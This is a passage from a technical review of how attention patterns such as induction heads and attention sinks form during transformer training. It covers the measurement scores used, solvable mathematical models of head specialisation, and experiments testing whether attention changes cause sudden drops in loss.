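HAPAX suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the difference. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads made the correct token less likely,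 which is another reason to test copying separately from prefix matching.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples in its prompt when it could not copy the answer from them. In one such task, the model sees several countries with their capitals and must name the capital of another country. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% across 34 tasks of this kind, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. When examples were allowed to share the correct answer, the ordinary model did slightly better, averaging 20.6% to the HAPAX model's 19.5%.

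Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The score that Olsson and colleagues used therefore mostly tracks copying, and their causal evidence is best read as evidence about copying. The main comparison used one seed per method, although two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

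### Predicting when induction heads appear

Since the phase change comes so early, its timing might depend on settings that are known before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (the number of sequences per update) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens per sequence). They located the point where the best prefix-matching score starts to climb, and fitted

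updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by the *B* · *C* tokens in each update gives the number of training tokens. The results for a context of 1,024 tokens are:

| Batch size | Predicted updates | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. The predictions correlated with the observed points at r = 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

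The formula doesn't transfer to every setup. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with about a million tokens per update and a context of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that the phase change starts before 400 million tokens, but it began at around 1 billion. Their context was longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested. Their learning rate was also still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the formula doesn't account for that increase.

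Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as the second "7" does in "7 2 9 4 7". Reliability is how often the token that followed it before then follows it again. They trained 60 small models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of English, with a different combination of the two for each. According to their fit, the best head reaches a score of about 0.5 when

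reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability has to be about 0.37 if 10% of tokens repeat an earlier one, and about 0.89 if only 1% do. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because copying is only useful if the earlier continuation predicts the next one well. In ordinary text, the amount of repetition affected how steeply the scores rose and how high they got, but did not significantly affect when they began to rise.

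*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether particular training examples trigger the abrupt rise. The examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly through training, and the heads still developed when 95% of the samples were masked during the window when they emerged. This suggests that the heads result from gradual accumulation, even though their scores change suddenly.

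### Attention sinks

The first-token score detects attention sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink if it gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average, over sequences of 64 tokens. A causal head with uniform attention would score 0.074. They concede that the 0.3 threshold has no principled basis. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B are sinks. They also found sinks in Pythia-14M, one of the smallest open language models.

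Sinks are common because softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to that head. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key aligns with most queries and its value vector is unusually short, so a head can attend to that token while adding little to the residual stream. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters.

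In a model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw attention sinks emerge between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after 1 to 2 billion tokens. That is within the range where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their small models, so the two changes may be hard to tell apart in such models.

### Does the picture hold in larger models?

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares when induction heads and sinks appear in three larger models, using about ten checkpoints of each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are standard transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE was trained on the same collection as OLMo 1B, but it activates only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

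Xu scores heads by selectivity, the ratio of the attention on the target to what a position would get if attention were uniform, using test sequences of 256 tokens. A head is counted in the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50, and in the previous-token circuit if it is at least 100. A head counts as a sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30 and is its highest for any pattern.

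The printed formula can't give a ratio above about 255, but some reported ratios are in the tens of thousands. The calculation probably compares the head's attention to the target with its actual attention to other positions, which becomes tiny when the head is very focused. The difference matters little near the threshold, because under either calculation a selectivity of 50 means that the head gives the target between 16% and 20% of its attention.

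The threshold of 50 came from the companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). In Pythia 410M, removing every head above that threshold reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. In the three larger models, the heads above it accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect.

The table gives the number of training tokens at the first checkpoint that reached each milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
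|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sinks are 10% of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks are 50% of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach the 50% milestone. At the 10% milestone, the gap in OLMoE is only about twofold, and in Pythia both changes show up at the same checkpoint. The order is clear in OLMo, where the three induction heads were in place before any head was a sink. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier.

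As in small models, induction heads formed early in all three models, within about the first 2% of training, but the set of heads changed later. Xu measured the overlap between each model's first and final sets of induction heads as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while other heads took over.

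An overlap of a third can occur without any heads being replaced. OLMo kept all of its early heads, and its overlap is low because others joined later. The final circuits also have only three or four heads, so a single head changes the figure a lot. Each model also comes from only one training run. Still, a falling prefix-matching score in one head doesn't mean that the model is losing the ability to copy.

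Xu removed some of the former induction heads to see whether they still mattered. Three in Pythia had become sinks. Removing them early in training reduced accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made no difference. One in OLMoE had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it at the end still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. That was most of OLMoE's accuracy, because the final models got only 4 to 5% of the test right.

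Xu explains this by treating the detection of earlier copies as a step in induction. The two-head circuit described above has no such step. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a different circuit that includes it, but that circuit needs position information in the residual stream, which models like OLMoE do not add. Removing the head shows that it matters, but not how it contributes.

### A different participation ratio

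Xu also reports a participation ratio that differs from Verma's in both its formula and what it describes. Verma's measures in how many ways the heads of a layer differ from one another. Xu calculates one for each head, from its outputs on 2,000 test sequences. The singular values of the matrix of outputs show how much the outputs vary along each direction. Squaring them and dividing by their sum gives shares pₖ, and

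participation ratio = exp(−Σ pₖ · log pₖ)

This ratio is the effective number from the section on entropy, applied to directions instead of positions. If the squared singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3.4, while Verma's formula gives 2.9. A head that produces the same output for every sequence has a ratio of 1.

In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Selectivity was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens but reached 172 by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Xu found that the ratio was elevated at or before the threshold crossing in all ten final induction heads across the three models.

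This lead is of limited use for forecasting, since Xu chose the ten heads because they had become induction heads, and many other heads also have high ratios. In the earliest layers of Pythia models, the ratio can be around 60 before any training, when attention is still random. A high ratio means that a head's output varies with its input, but it does not indicate which pattern, if any, the head will learn.

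### How sinks distort average entropy

Sinks can dominate a plot of average attention entropy. In a simplified example, each sink head in OLMo puts 0.8 of its weight on the first of 256 positions and spreads the rest evenly, while every other head attends evenly to all 256. A sink then has an entropy of 1.61 nats, and any other head has 5.55 nats. The share of sinks in OLMo rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens. In this example, that rise would lower average entropy by 47%, from 5.25 to 2.78 nats.

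OLMo's three induction heads would have a far smaller effect. If each went from attending uniformly to attending to a single position, the average entropy over all 256 heads would fall by only 0.065 nats, or about 1%. Average entropy would therefore barely change when a circuit with a known function forms, but would drop sharply when heads stop attending to most of the text.

Experiments confirm that sinks can become more common without predictions improving. When Gu and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of sinks rose from 18% to 41%, while validation loss rose slightly from 3.73 to 3.80. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that sinks can also be reduced without much change in loss. In models with the architecture of Pythia 410M, adding a gate that rescales the output of attention kept first-token attention much lower throughout training, and next-token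 loss, estimated from the models' internal vectors, was comparable with and without the gate. A plot of average entropy should therefore be accompanied by the first-token score.

### Patterns that nobody specified

The main weakness of pattern scores is that they find only the patterns researchers have specified in advance. For example, the first-token score misses sinks elsewhere in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found such sinks in 11 model families. These sinks tend to appear in the middle layers, where the sink on the first token weakens. If a head's first-token score falls there, the head could appear to have returned to useful attention when it has only switched to another sink.

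A score can also miss heads that contribute to the ability it is meant to detect. One OLMoE head attends to earlier copies of the current token and never had an induction selectivity above 1. When Xu removed it, accuracy on the induction test fell by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 points for randomly chosen heads in the same layer.

Adding more patterns to the list helps only if someone thinks of the right ones. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a six-layer model that formed in the second half of training and was not an induction head. Removing it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change would have. They listed it among their unexplained findings because they could not tell what it does.

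## Mathematical models of how attention patterns appear

Experiments show that attention patterns can appear suddenly and that heads can become similar before they diverge, but don't explain why. Several groups have looked for an explanation in solvable models, which use tasks and networks so simple that a few equations describe the attention weights. Researchers can then derive when a pattern should appear and compare the prediction with ordinary training.

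### Order parameters and orders of transition

The models use terms from statistical physics. An order parameter, such as the net magnetisation of a piece of iron, is a single number that distinguishes one state of a large system from another. For an attention head, it could be the strength of a copying pattern. A control parameter is whatever the researcher varies, such as the temperature of the iron or the number of training examples.

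At a second-order phase transition, the order parameter leaves zero continuously. At a first-order transition, it jumps. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain the difference with a cost that the system minimises. In the examples below, *m* is the order parameter, *x* is how far the control parameter has moved past the transition, and the other numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic:

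second-order cost = −(x/2) · m² + m⁴/4

first-order cost = ((1 − x)/2) · m² − m⁴ + m⁶/2

| x | Size of m at the lowest second-order cost | Size of m at the lowest first-order cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.02 |

In the second-order case, the valley at zero flattens and its lowest point moves away from zero. Random fluctuations in *m* grow as the transition approaches, which gives some warning. In the first-order case, a separate valley forms away from zero and eventually becomes deeper. The valley at zero remains until *x* reaches 1, so a system that only moves downhill can stay there long after a better solution exists.

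Strictly speaking, phase transitions occur only in infinitely large systems. In a real network, the change is always somewhat rounded.

### One head learns to copy

Lavie and colleagues studied how a head learns to attend to the previous token, which is the first step in the circuit behind induction heads. Their network has one layer with a single head, no causal mask and no MLP. Each input sequence has 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. The network must output the preceding token at each position, except at the first, where it must output the last token of the sequence.

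The theory is Bayesian and doesn't follow training step by step. It asks which attention matrix is most probable after the network has seen *P* training sequences. Before any data, small attention scores are the most probable, and these spread attention evenly. The data favour whatever pattern predicts the answers, and their influence grows with *P*. Because the task treats all positions alike, the attention matrix reduces to a mixture:

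attention = (1 − s) · uniform + s · copying

The order parameter is *s*, apart from a constant factor. For 25 tokens, it determines two of the measures discussed earlier:

| s | Attention entropy (nats) | Previous-token score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With softmax attention, *s* jumps at around 300 training sequences, and the loss drops abruptly. This is a first-order transition, so entropy and the previous-token score would jump too.

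Linear attention leaves out softmax and uses the scores directly, divided by the sequence length. When all scores are zero, a linear head takes no information from the context, whereas a softmax head attends evenly to every token. The linear head must therefore first learn to use the context, which it does through a second-order transition to uniform attention. The theory predicts this transition at about 23 sequences, though the paper's description of the experiments gives about 100. Over the next several hundred sequences, uniform attention gradually turns into copying. Lavie and colleagues call this change a crossover because it would remain smooth even in an infinitely large system. Entropy can't be used to track these changes because linear attention weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

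To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They used the optimiser Adam, followed by a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution. The order parameters agreed closely with the predictions, and the predicted threshold for softmax also held when they varied the sequence length and the vocabulary. Every softmax run reached the best solution, but some Adam runs with linear attention got stuck in a worse one, and the researchers excluded those runs based on their loss.

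The control parameter in this theory is the amount of data, not training time. Each point on the curve is a separate network trained on its own dataset. According to the theory, a softmax network trained on 200 sequences would not learn to copy even with longer training, because near-uniform attention is the best solution for that much data. The theory doesn't predict how quickly attention changes during a training run on 400 sequences.

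The paper claims that a first-order transition makes copying "intrinsically unpredictable" from observable quantities. This claim applies to someone who repeatedly adds data and retrains, looking for a warning that copying is about to appear. It doesn't rule out a warning within a single run, and Gopalani and Hu saw attention on the correct positions rise while the loss barely fell.

### Heads that agree and then separate

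A model with one head cannot explain why heads specialise. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) gave several heads the task of finding one relevant token in a sequence. Each token is a long list of random numbers, and the relevant one also contains a signal. In the simplest version, the signal has a fixed part and a part whose sign is random in each sequence.

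Each head learns a single vector, and a token's score before softmax is its dot product with that vector. The network averages the heads' outputs, without any learned value or output matrices. The order parameters are each head's alignment with the two parts of the signal and the overlap between heads.

The constant part of the signal is useful to every head, so all of them quickly align with it. The flipping part is useful only if the heads take opposite sides. A head that looks for the positive sign finds the token more easily in half of the sequences and less easily in the rest, while its partner does the reverse. If the heads were exactly identical, however, nothing would push them apart. They separate only because their random starting vectors differ slightly, and this difference grows exponentially:

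difference(t) = difference(0) · e^(ct)

The starting difference is roughly 1/√D, where *D* is the number of entries in each token. For *D* = 10,000, the difference starts at about 0.01 and takes a time of 3.0/c to grow 20-fold to 0.2. For *D* = 1,000,000, it starts at 0.001 and takes 5.3/c to reach 0.2.

This is one reason why a long plateau can end in an apparently sudden change, even if nothing special happens at that point. Growing from 0.01 to 0.02 takes as long as growing from 0.1 to 0.2, but only the second change would be noticeable on a plot.

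Sagitova and colleagues compared their equations with simulated training at *D* = 10,000, using two heads and new data at every step. The heads began to learn the constant part after about 50 steps and separated after about 500. The equations matched the simulation very well, but only when both started from the same initial values, because the exact time of separation depends on the random differences between heads.

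When the signal has several varying parts, the heads separate along one part at a time, starting with the strongest. Each softmax head usually learns a combination of the parts. With two parts, for example, four heads learn the four combinations of signs. In an experiment with handwritten digits hidden among patches of noise, each softmax head likewise learned a mixture of digits.

Verma's grokking networks showed a similar rise and fall in head similarity, but their heads separated only after test accuracy was high. In this model, predictions improve because the heads separate, so the model doesn't directly explain Verma's result.

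### How data and training time are related

*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the same task but gives the network a fixed set of sequences. It reports a second-order transition as the number of sequences divided by *D* increases. The two heads are the same until this ratio passes a threshold, after which they take opposite sides of the flipping signal and the test error falls faster as data increase.

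An exception occurs when the penalty on large parameters is weak and the dataset size is in an intermediate range. The heads then differ because they fit random details of the training sequences, while remaining equally aligned with the signal. Head similarity would fall even though neither head had specialised in anything useful. Similarly, the heads in Verma's networks came to differ in entropy when the networks were trained on random labels.

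For a version of the task without a constant signal, Catteau and colleagues derived a link between the data and the time that heads need to specialise:

T / log(√D / η) = N / (λD) = 1/C

Here *T* is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, η is the scale of the starting parameters, *N* is the number of sequences at the transition and λ is the strength of the penalty. *C* measures how steeply the loss curves downwards when the heads begin to specialise. If *C* doubles, specialisation takes half the time and half the data.

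The equation holds only for the first specialisation, with a very strong penalty, tiny starting parameters and very large *D*, but it shows how one property of the loss can determine both thresholds. When training never repeats an example, training time and the amount of data increase together, so either could cause a jump.

The researchers then looked for a similar effect in a small version of BERT, which they trained from scratch on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs at each size. They measured how often a head's strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent. The best head's score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, and the loss on held-out text also changed abruptly. Catteau and colleagues note that experiments on finite networks can't prove that this is a phase transition. The results also varied more between seeds near the rise, and they suggest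 that this variation could help locate such transitions.

### Competition, then a division of work

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* describes a task closer to language modelling. The next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four. A different matrix determines the influence of each group. The influence weakens with distance, in the ratio 2.89 : 1.7 : 1 from the nearest group to the farthest.

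The researchers trained a transformer with one layer and three heads on this task. Attention was uniform at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000, each head attended to its own group. The researchers call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

To find out what the network had learned at each stage, the researchers compared it with transformers that could read only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. As training progressed, its predictions came closest first to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The network therefore learned to attend to each group of tokens and to use it in its predictions at the same stage.

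The mathematical version replaces each group with a single position and the classification task with regression. Each head *k* has attention weights sₖ and a value matrix Vₖ, and training minimises

½ ‖G − Σₖ Vₖ ⊗ sₖ‖²

where *G* contains the correct matrix for every position, and ⊗ combines a value matrix with the positions it acts on. From uniform attention, the value matrices change first. Attention then shifts at a rate that depends on the square of each position's influence. In the paper's simulation with 40 positions and the ratio above, it initially rises about three times as fast at the most important position as at the next, and about 12 times as fast as at the third.

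Since this pull is the same for all heads, they move together. If they are identical, each ends up supplying a third of the value matrix for the most important position. Small differences between the heads then grow until one separates from the others. The time before this happens increases with the logarithm of how similar the heads were at the start, much as in the model of Sagitova and colleagues. In an experiment with a simplified transformer whose heads started out identical, the network learned only the nearest group.

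The departing head's value matrix begins to adapt to the new position while some of the head's attention is still on the old one, which adds a temporary error to the prediction. The remaining heads cancel this error by adjusting their value matrices, so the change isn't visible in their attention weights. A simplified transformer trained on the original task showed the same cancellation.

The proof is incomplete because it assumes that the departing head already favours the next position and never returns to the old one. The experiments are more general, as the stages also appeared with different optimisers, with two layers and with unlimited new sequences. The stages therefore don't require a shortage of data, but limited data can still stop the process early. With 600 training sequences, the network gave the farthest group very little attention even after it had begun to overfit.

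### Which measures would register these events

In the three-group task, the first prediction in each sequence can use exactly 12 earlier tokens. If the heads divide their attention evenly within each group, the measures would change as follows.

| Stage | Mean entropy (nats) | Entropy spread (nats) | Head similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 2.48 | 0 | 1 |
| All heads on the nearest group | 1.39 | 0 | 1 |
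| One head halfway to the middle group | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| That head entirely on the middle group | 1.39 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One head on each group | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Mean entropy detects the competitive phase but not the lasting division of work among heads, because every group has four tokens. Entropy spread rises only while a head's attention is shifting. Head similarity shows the division clearly, but it stays at 1 throughout the competitive phase because uniform heads are already identical. Only a pattern score for each group would show what each head had learned.

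Entropy spread would also miss specialisation in the model of Sagitova and colleagues. Suppose both heads initially give the relevant token 0.4 of their attention and four other tokens 0.15 each. After the heads separate, the one that matches the signal's sign gives the relevant token 0.8, and the other attends evenly to all five tokens. Their similarity falls from 1 to 0.55, and mean entropy falls from 1.50 to 1.19 nats. But each head matches the sign in half of the sequences, so both have the same average entropy and the spread remains zero.

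A model can make progress in training without lowering its attention entropy. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer on sequences where each token either repeats the one before it or comes from a fixed distribution with one especially common token. The embeddings and output layer change first, while attention barely changes. Attention then concentrates on the common token, and later spreads out again as the embeddings adapt. Small differences among the rarer tokens eventually start another cycle. Entropy would fall and then rise within each cycle, even if nothing were wrong with the training. The predicted stages also appeared in experiments on Wikipedia text and simple stories.

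### How far the results carry over

All of these theories describe a single layer, but the two heads of an induction circuit are in different layers and may affect each other's timing. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer transformer with a causal mask the natural next step, partly because the extra layer might change the type of transition.

The data also have an unusually clear structure. In the three-group task, the stages were less distinct when the groups had similar influence, and two stages merged when the groups' influence was equal. When the groups overlapped, it was no longer clear which positions mattered most, and networks with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders. Natural text contains many overlapping patterns, so there is little reason to expect the same clear sequence of stages.

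Fixed output weights are a more serious limitation for the models of Sagitova and Catteau and their colleagues. When these weights are fixed, the value matrices cannot compensate for one another as they do in the three-group task. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) provides some evidence that this limitation matters. In one of its tasks, the network must attend to two target symbols. When the researchers trained all parameters together, two of the four heads reliably learned to attend to one symbol each. When they trained only the attention parameters, or trained the parts in separate phases, one head learned its symbol well but the second was much weaker. A theory that holds the output weights fixed could therefore be wrong about whether a second head specialises, as well as when.

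A sudden improvement doesn't require a sudden change in any one head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction heads and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. It also notes that the link between head specialisation and this kind of staged learning is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

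## Whether attention changes cause or predict the jump

Attention often changes around the time a small transformer suddenly improves. A researcher might make any of four claims about this, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

| Claim about an attention measure | Experiment it needs |
|---|---|
| It changes with the jump | Record the measure and the loss in the same runs, over several seeds |
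| It changes before the jump | Record both often enough to order them, and decide beforehand what counts as a change |
| It forecasts the jump | Fix a rule, apply it to new runs (including some that never improve), and compare it with a simple rule based on the loss |
| It reflects the cause of the jump | Change attention during training, leave the rest alone, and see whether the jump moves |

A measure can forecast a jump without reflecting its cause if some earlier change in the network produces both the jump and the change in the measure. Even a measure that reflects the cause is useless for forecasting if it changes within the same few steps as the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers derive a measure from the finished network, then apply it to checkpoints they have already saved.

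### Attention progress on the moving-window sum

Gopalani and Hu designed their main task so that the correct positions are known. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and produces 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number. Every later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input number in the same place and the input number before it. With three numbers instead of 16, a sequence might be "3 9 12 | 3 12 4", because 3 + 9 is 12, and 9 + 12 is 21, which is 4 modulo 17.

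Gopalani and Hu trained a network with one layer and one head on 256 new sequences at every step, so it couldn't lower its loss by memorising. They used linear attention, without softmax, because earlier work had suggested that softmax causes abrupt learning by making gradients vanish, and they wanted to exclude that explanation. Networks with softmax also had a plateau, and it was longer.

The attention progress measure is the share of attention that falls on the positions each output depends on:

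attention progress = Σ |a(i, j)| over the correct pairs / Σ |a(i, j)| over all pairs

This is a pattern score with absolute values, which it needs because linear attention can give negative weights. In the short sequence above, the third output depends on 9 and 12. Suppose the head has these weights when it produces that output:

| Visible token | 3 | 9 | 12 | separator | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
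| Attention | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The correct tokens have 2.1 of the total absolute attention weight of 2.5, so attention progress is 0.84. Without absolute values, the −0.2 on the separator would cancel the weights on the other wrong tokens, and the head would get a perfect score of 1.

With 16 numbers, only 31 of the 392 pairs available to the output rows are correct, so a head that attends equally everywhere would score about 0.08. A high score doesn't guarantee success, since a head that reads only one of the two numbers in each sum can also score 1.

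During training, the measure rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8, and the rise began while the loss was almost flat, so attention changed before the jump. In about the first 50 steps, the network's outputs also became repetitive, with about 80% of output tokens the same as the next one. The vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both tendencies weakened as attention improved. The curves alone can't show whether better attention ended the repetition or something else drove both.

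An early rise is weak evidence of a cause for another reason. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, describe a toy model whose output is the product of three learned vectors. With a single number in place of each vector and a target of 1, its loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

If *a*, *b* and *c* all grow from 0 to 0.5, their product is only 0.125 and the loss is still 77% of its starting value. When they reach 0.8, the loss is down to 24%. Someone who tracked only *a* would see it rise well before the main drop in loss, but they would see the same early rise if they tracked only *b* or *c*.

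### Changing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention changes cause the jump by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant, in every output row except the first. With a constant of 10, the network converged sooner, whether the change began at step 0, 25, 50 or 75. With a constant of 0.5 or 0.2 from the start, it took much longer. For a head with an attention progress of 0.08, a constant of 10 immediately raises it to 0.47, and 0.2 lowers it to 0.02.

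The constant also multiplies the gradients of the correct scores, so it changes both where the network starts and how fast it learns those scores. Gopalani and Hu avoided this problem in another experiment, where they took some parts from a trained network, kept them fixed, and trained the other parts from scratch.

| Parts fixed at their trained values | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau |
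| Embeddings, query and key matrices | Much faster learning, no significant plateau |
| Embeddings and all four attention matrices | Slightly faster still |
| MLP | Plateau remains |
| Embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains |

A head's attention depends on the embeddings, so the researchers had to fix the two together. Since the embeddings didn't help without the attention matrices, the gain must have come mainly from the correct attention.

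The comparison with the MLP is uneven because a trained MLP works on vectors in the format that its original attention layer produced, so a new attention layer has to learn that format as well as the right positions. The result still shows that correct attention was enough to remove the plateau, while a correct MLP was not. Gopalani and Hu acknowledge that they don't know why the network learns the right positions so slowly.

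Baherwani and colleagues used a similar intervention with softmax attention. They added a constant to the score of each correct position in every head before softmax. This can have a large effect even when a head initially attends to all positions equally. For example, if three of 1,000 positions are correct, they initially receive 0.3% of the attention, and adding 5 to their scores raises that to 31%.

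In one version of the linear-map task, each of the 16 new bits depends on eight of the original bits. An ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added bias converged in under 1,000.

The bias had the same effect on a task based on cellular automata. Each example has 16 rows of coloured cells, and each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. A lookup table gives the colour for each combination, and the network must infer from the earlier rows which of 256 tables applies. The relevant cells are always in the same relative place, but they are harder to find when the rows are longer. Without the bias, the plateau lengthened as the rows did, and with 512 cells per row no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length.

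When researchers directed the network's attention to the right cells, it could learn to combine them within a few hundred steps, even when the task included 256 different rules. This suggests that finding the right positions accounts for most of the delay in these tasks.

### When correct attention is not enough

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found in a study of induction heads that correct attention in one head doesn't always remove the jump. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence contains two images with randomly chosen labels, followed by an image from one of the same two classes, and the network has to give the matching label. During the plateau, it splits its prediction evenly between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads form, and accuracy rises to almost 100%.

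The researchers replaced parts of the computation with ideal versions from the first training step onwards, which they call clamping.

| Computation supplied from the start | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Abrupt drop, lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar abrupt drop |
| The whole first layer | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
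| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth decline |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Closer to a smooth decline |

The jump therefore still occurred with a perfect previous-token pattern. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that three processes together produce the jump: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. Copying depends on the value and output matrices, so measures of attention weights do not capture it.

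Copying can also determine when the jump happens. With more image classes, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, so correct attention and the jump both came later. Increasing the number of possible labels also delayed the jump, but it did so by making copying much slower to learn, without delaying matching or correct attention.

Some similar evidence exists for natural language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study of masked language models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides. The study found that attention following a sentence's grammatical structure appears before the models improve on a grammar test, and that suppressing this attention during training delays the improvement.

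### Patching later attention into an earlier checkpoint

For most language tasks, nobody can list the correct positions in advance. Baherwani and colleagues instead took the attention patterns from a later checkpoint of the same model. They applied this procedure to their Pythia runs, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters:

1. For a given prompt, find the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's top prediction.
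2. Run the prompt through that checkpoint and save each head's attention matrix.
3. Run the prompt through the preceding checkpoint, but replace one head's attention matrix with the saved one. The head keeps its older value vectors, and the rest of the model stays the same.
4. Record how much the probability of the correct token changes, and repeat for every head.
5. Select the 16 heads with the largest increases and patch them together.

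The tasks were to repeat a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Patching recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more of it. The heads selected for repeating a string included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the text to copy, and the task required both.

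The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of the other components it needed. However, patching only shows what was missing at that checkpoint, which doesn't establish what determined the timing of the jump. The two checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the other components may have developed only shortly before the jump. Patching the saved attention matrices also transfers the results of other computations, because a later head's attention depends on what earlier heads and MLPs have written to the residual stream.

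The choice of heads is another difficulty, because Baherwani and colleagues selected them for their effect on the same prompt that they used to show the combined effect. They checked how well the choice carried over to other prompts, using the string-repetition task and the 410-million-parameter model. The sets of 16 heads chosen on two different prompts shared about six heads on average. The overlap (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both sets) was 0.23, compared with 0.05 by chance. In the weakest seed, the sets shared only two heads, and the overlap was 1.4 times chance. Many of the heads are therefore specific to a prompt. Choosing heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stricter test, especially alongside a control with 16 random heads.

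The researchers also excluded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every reading position between the two checkpoints, because these heads behaved like attention sinks. Many of them would otherwise have ranked near the top. Excluding them makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret, but they had also raised the probability of the correct token, so the interpretable patterns may be only part of the explanation.

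### Changing how much the heads differ

None of these experiments tested whether it matters how much the heads differ from one another. Verma did so in 60 runs on modular addition, with ten seeds at each of two weight decays, 0.015 and 0.05, in three groups:

- The control group trained normally.
- In another group, Verma re-initialised two of the eight heads at the epoch when entropy spread peaked, usually between 1,000 and 2,000.
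- In the last group, Verma clipped the size of the weights at the same epoch, to see whether a disturbance that left the heads' patterns alone would have the same effect.

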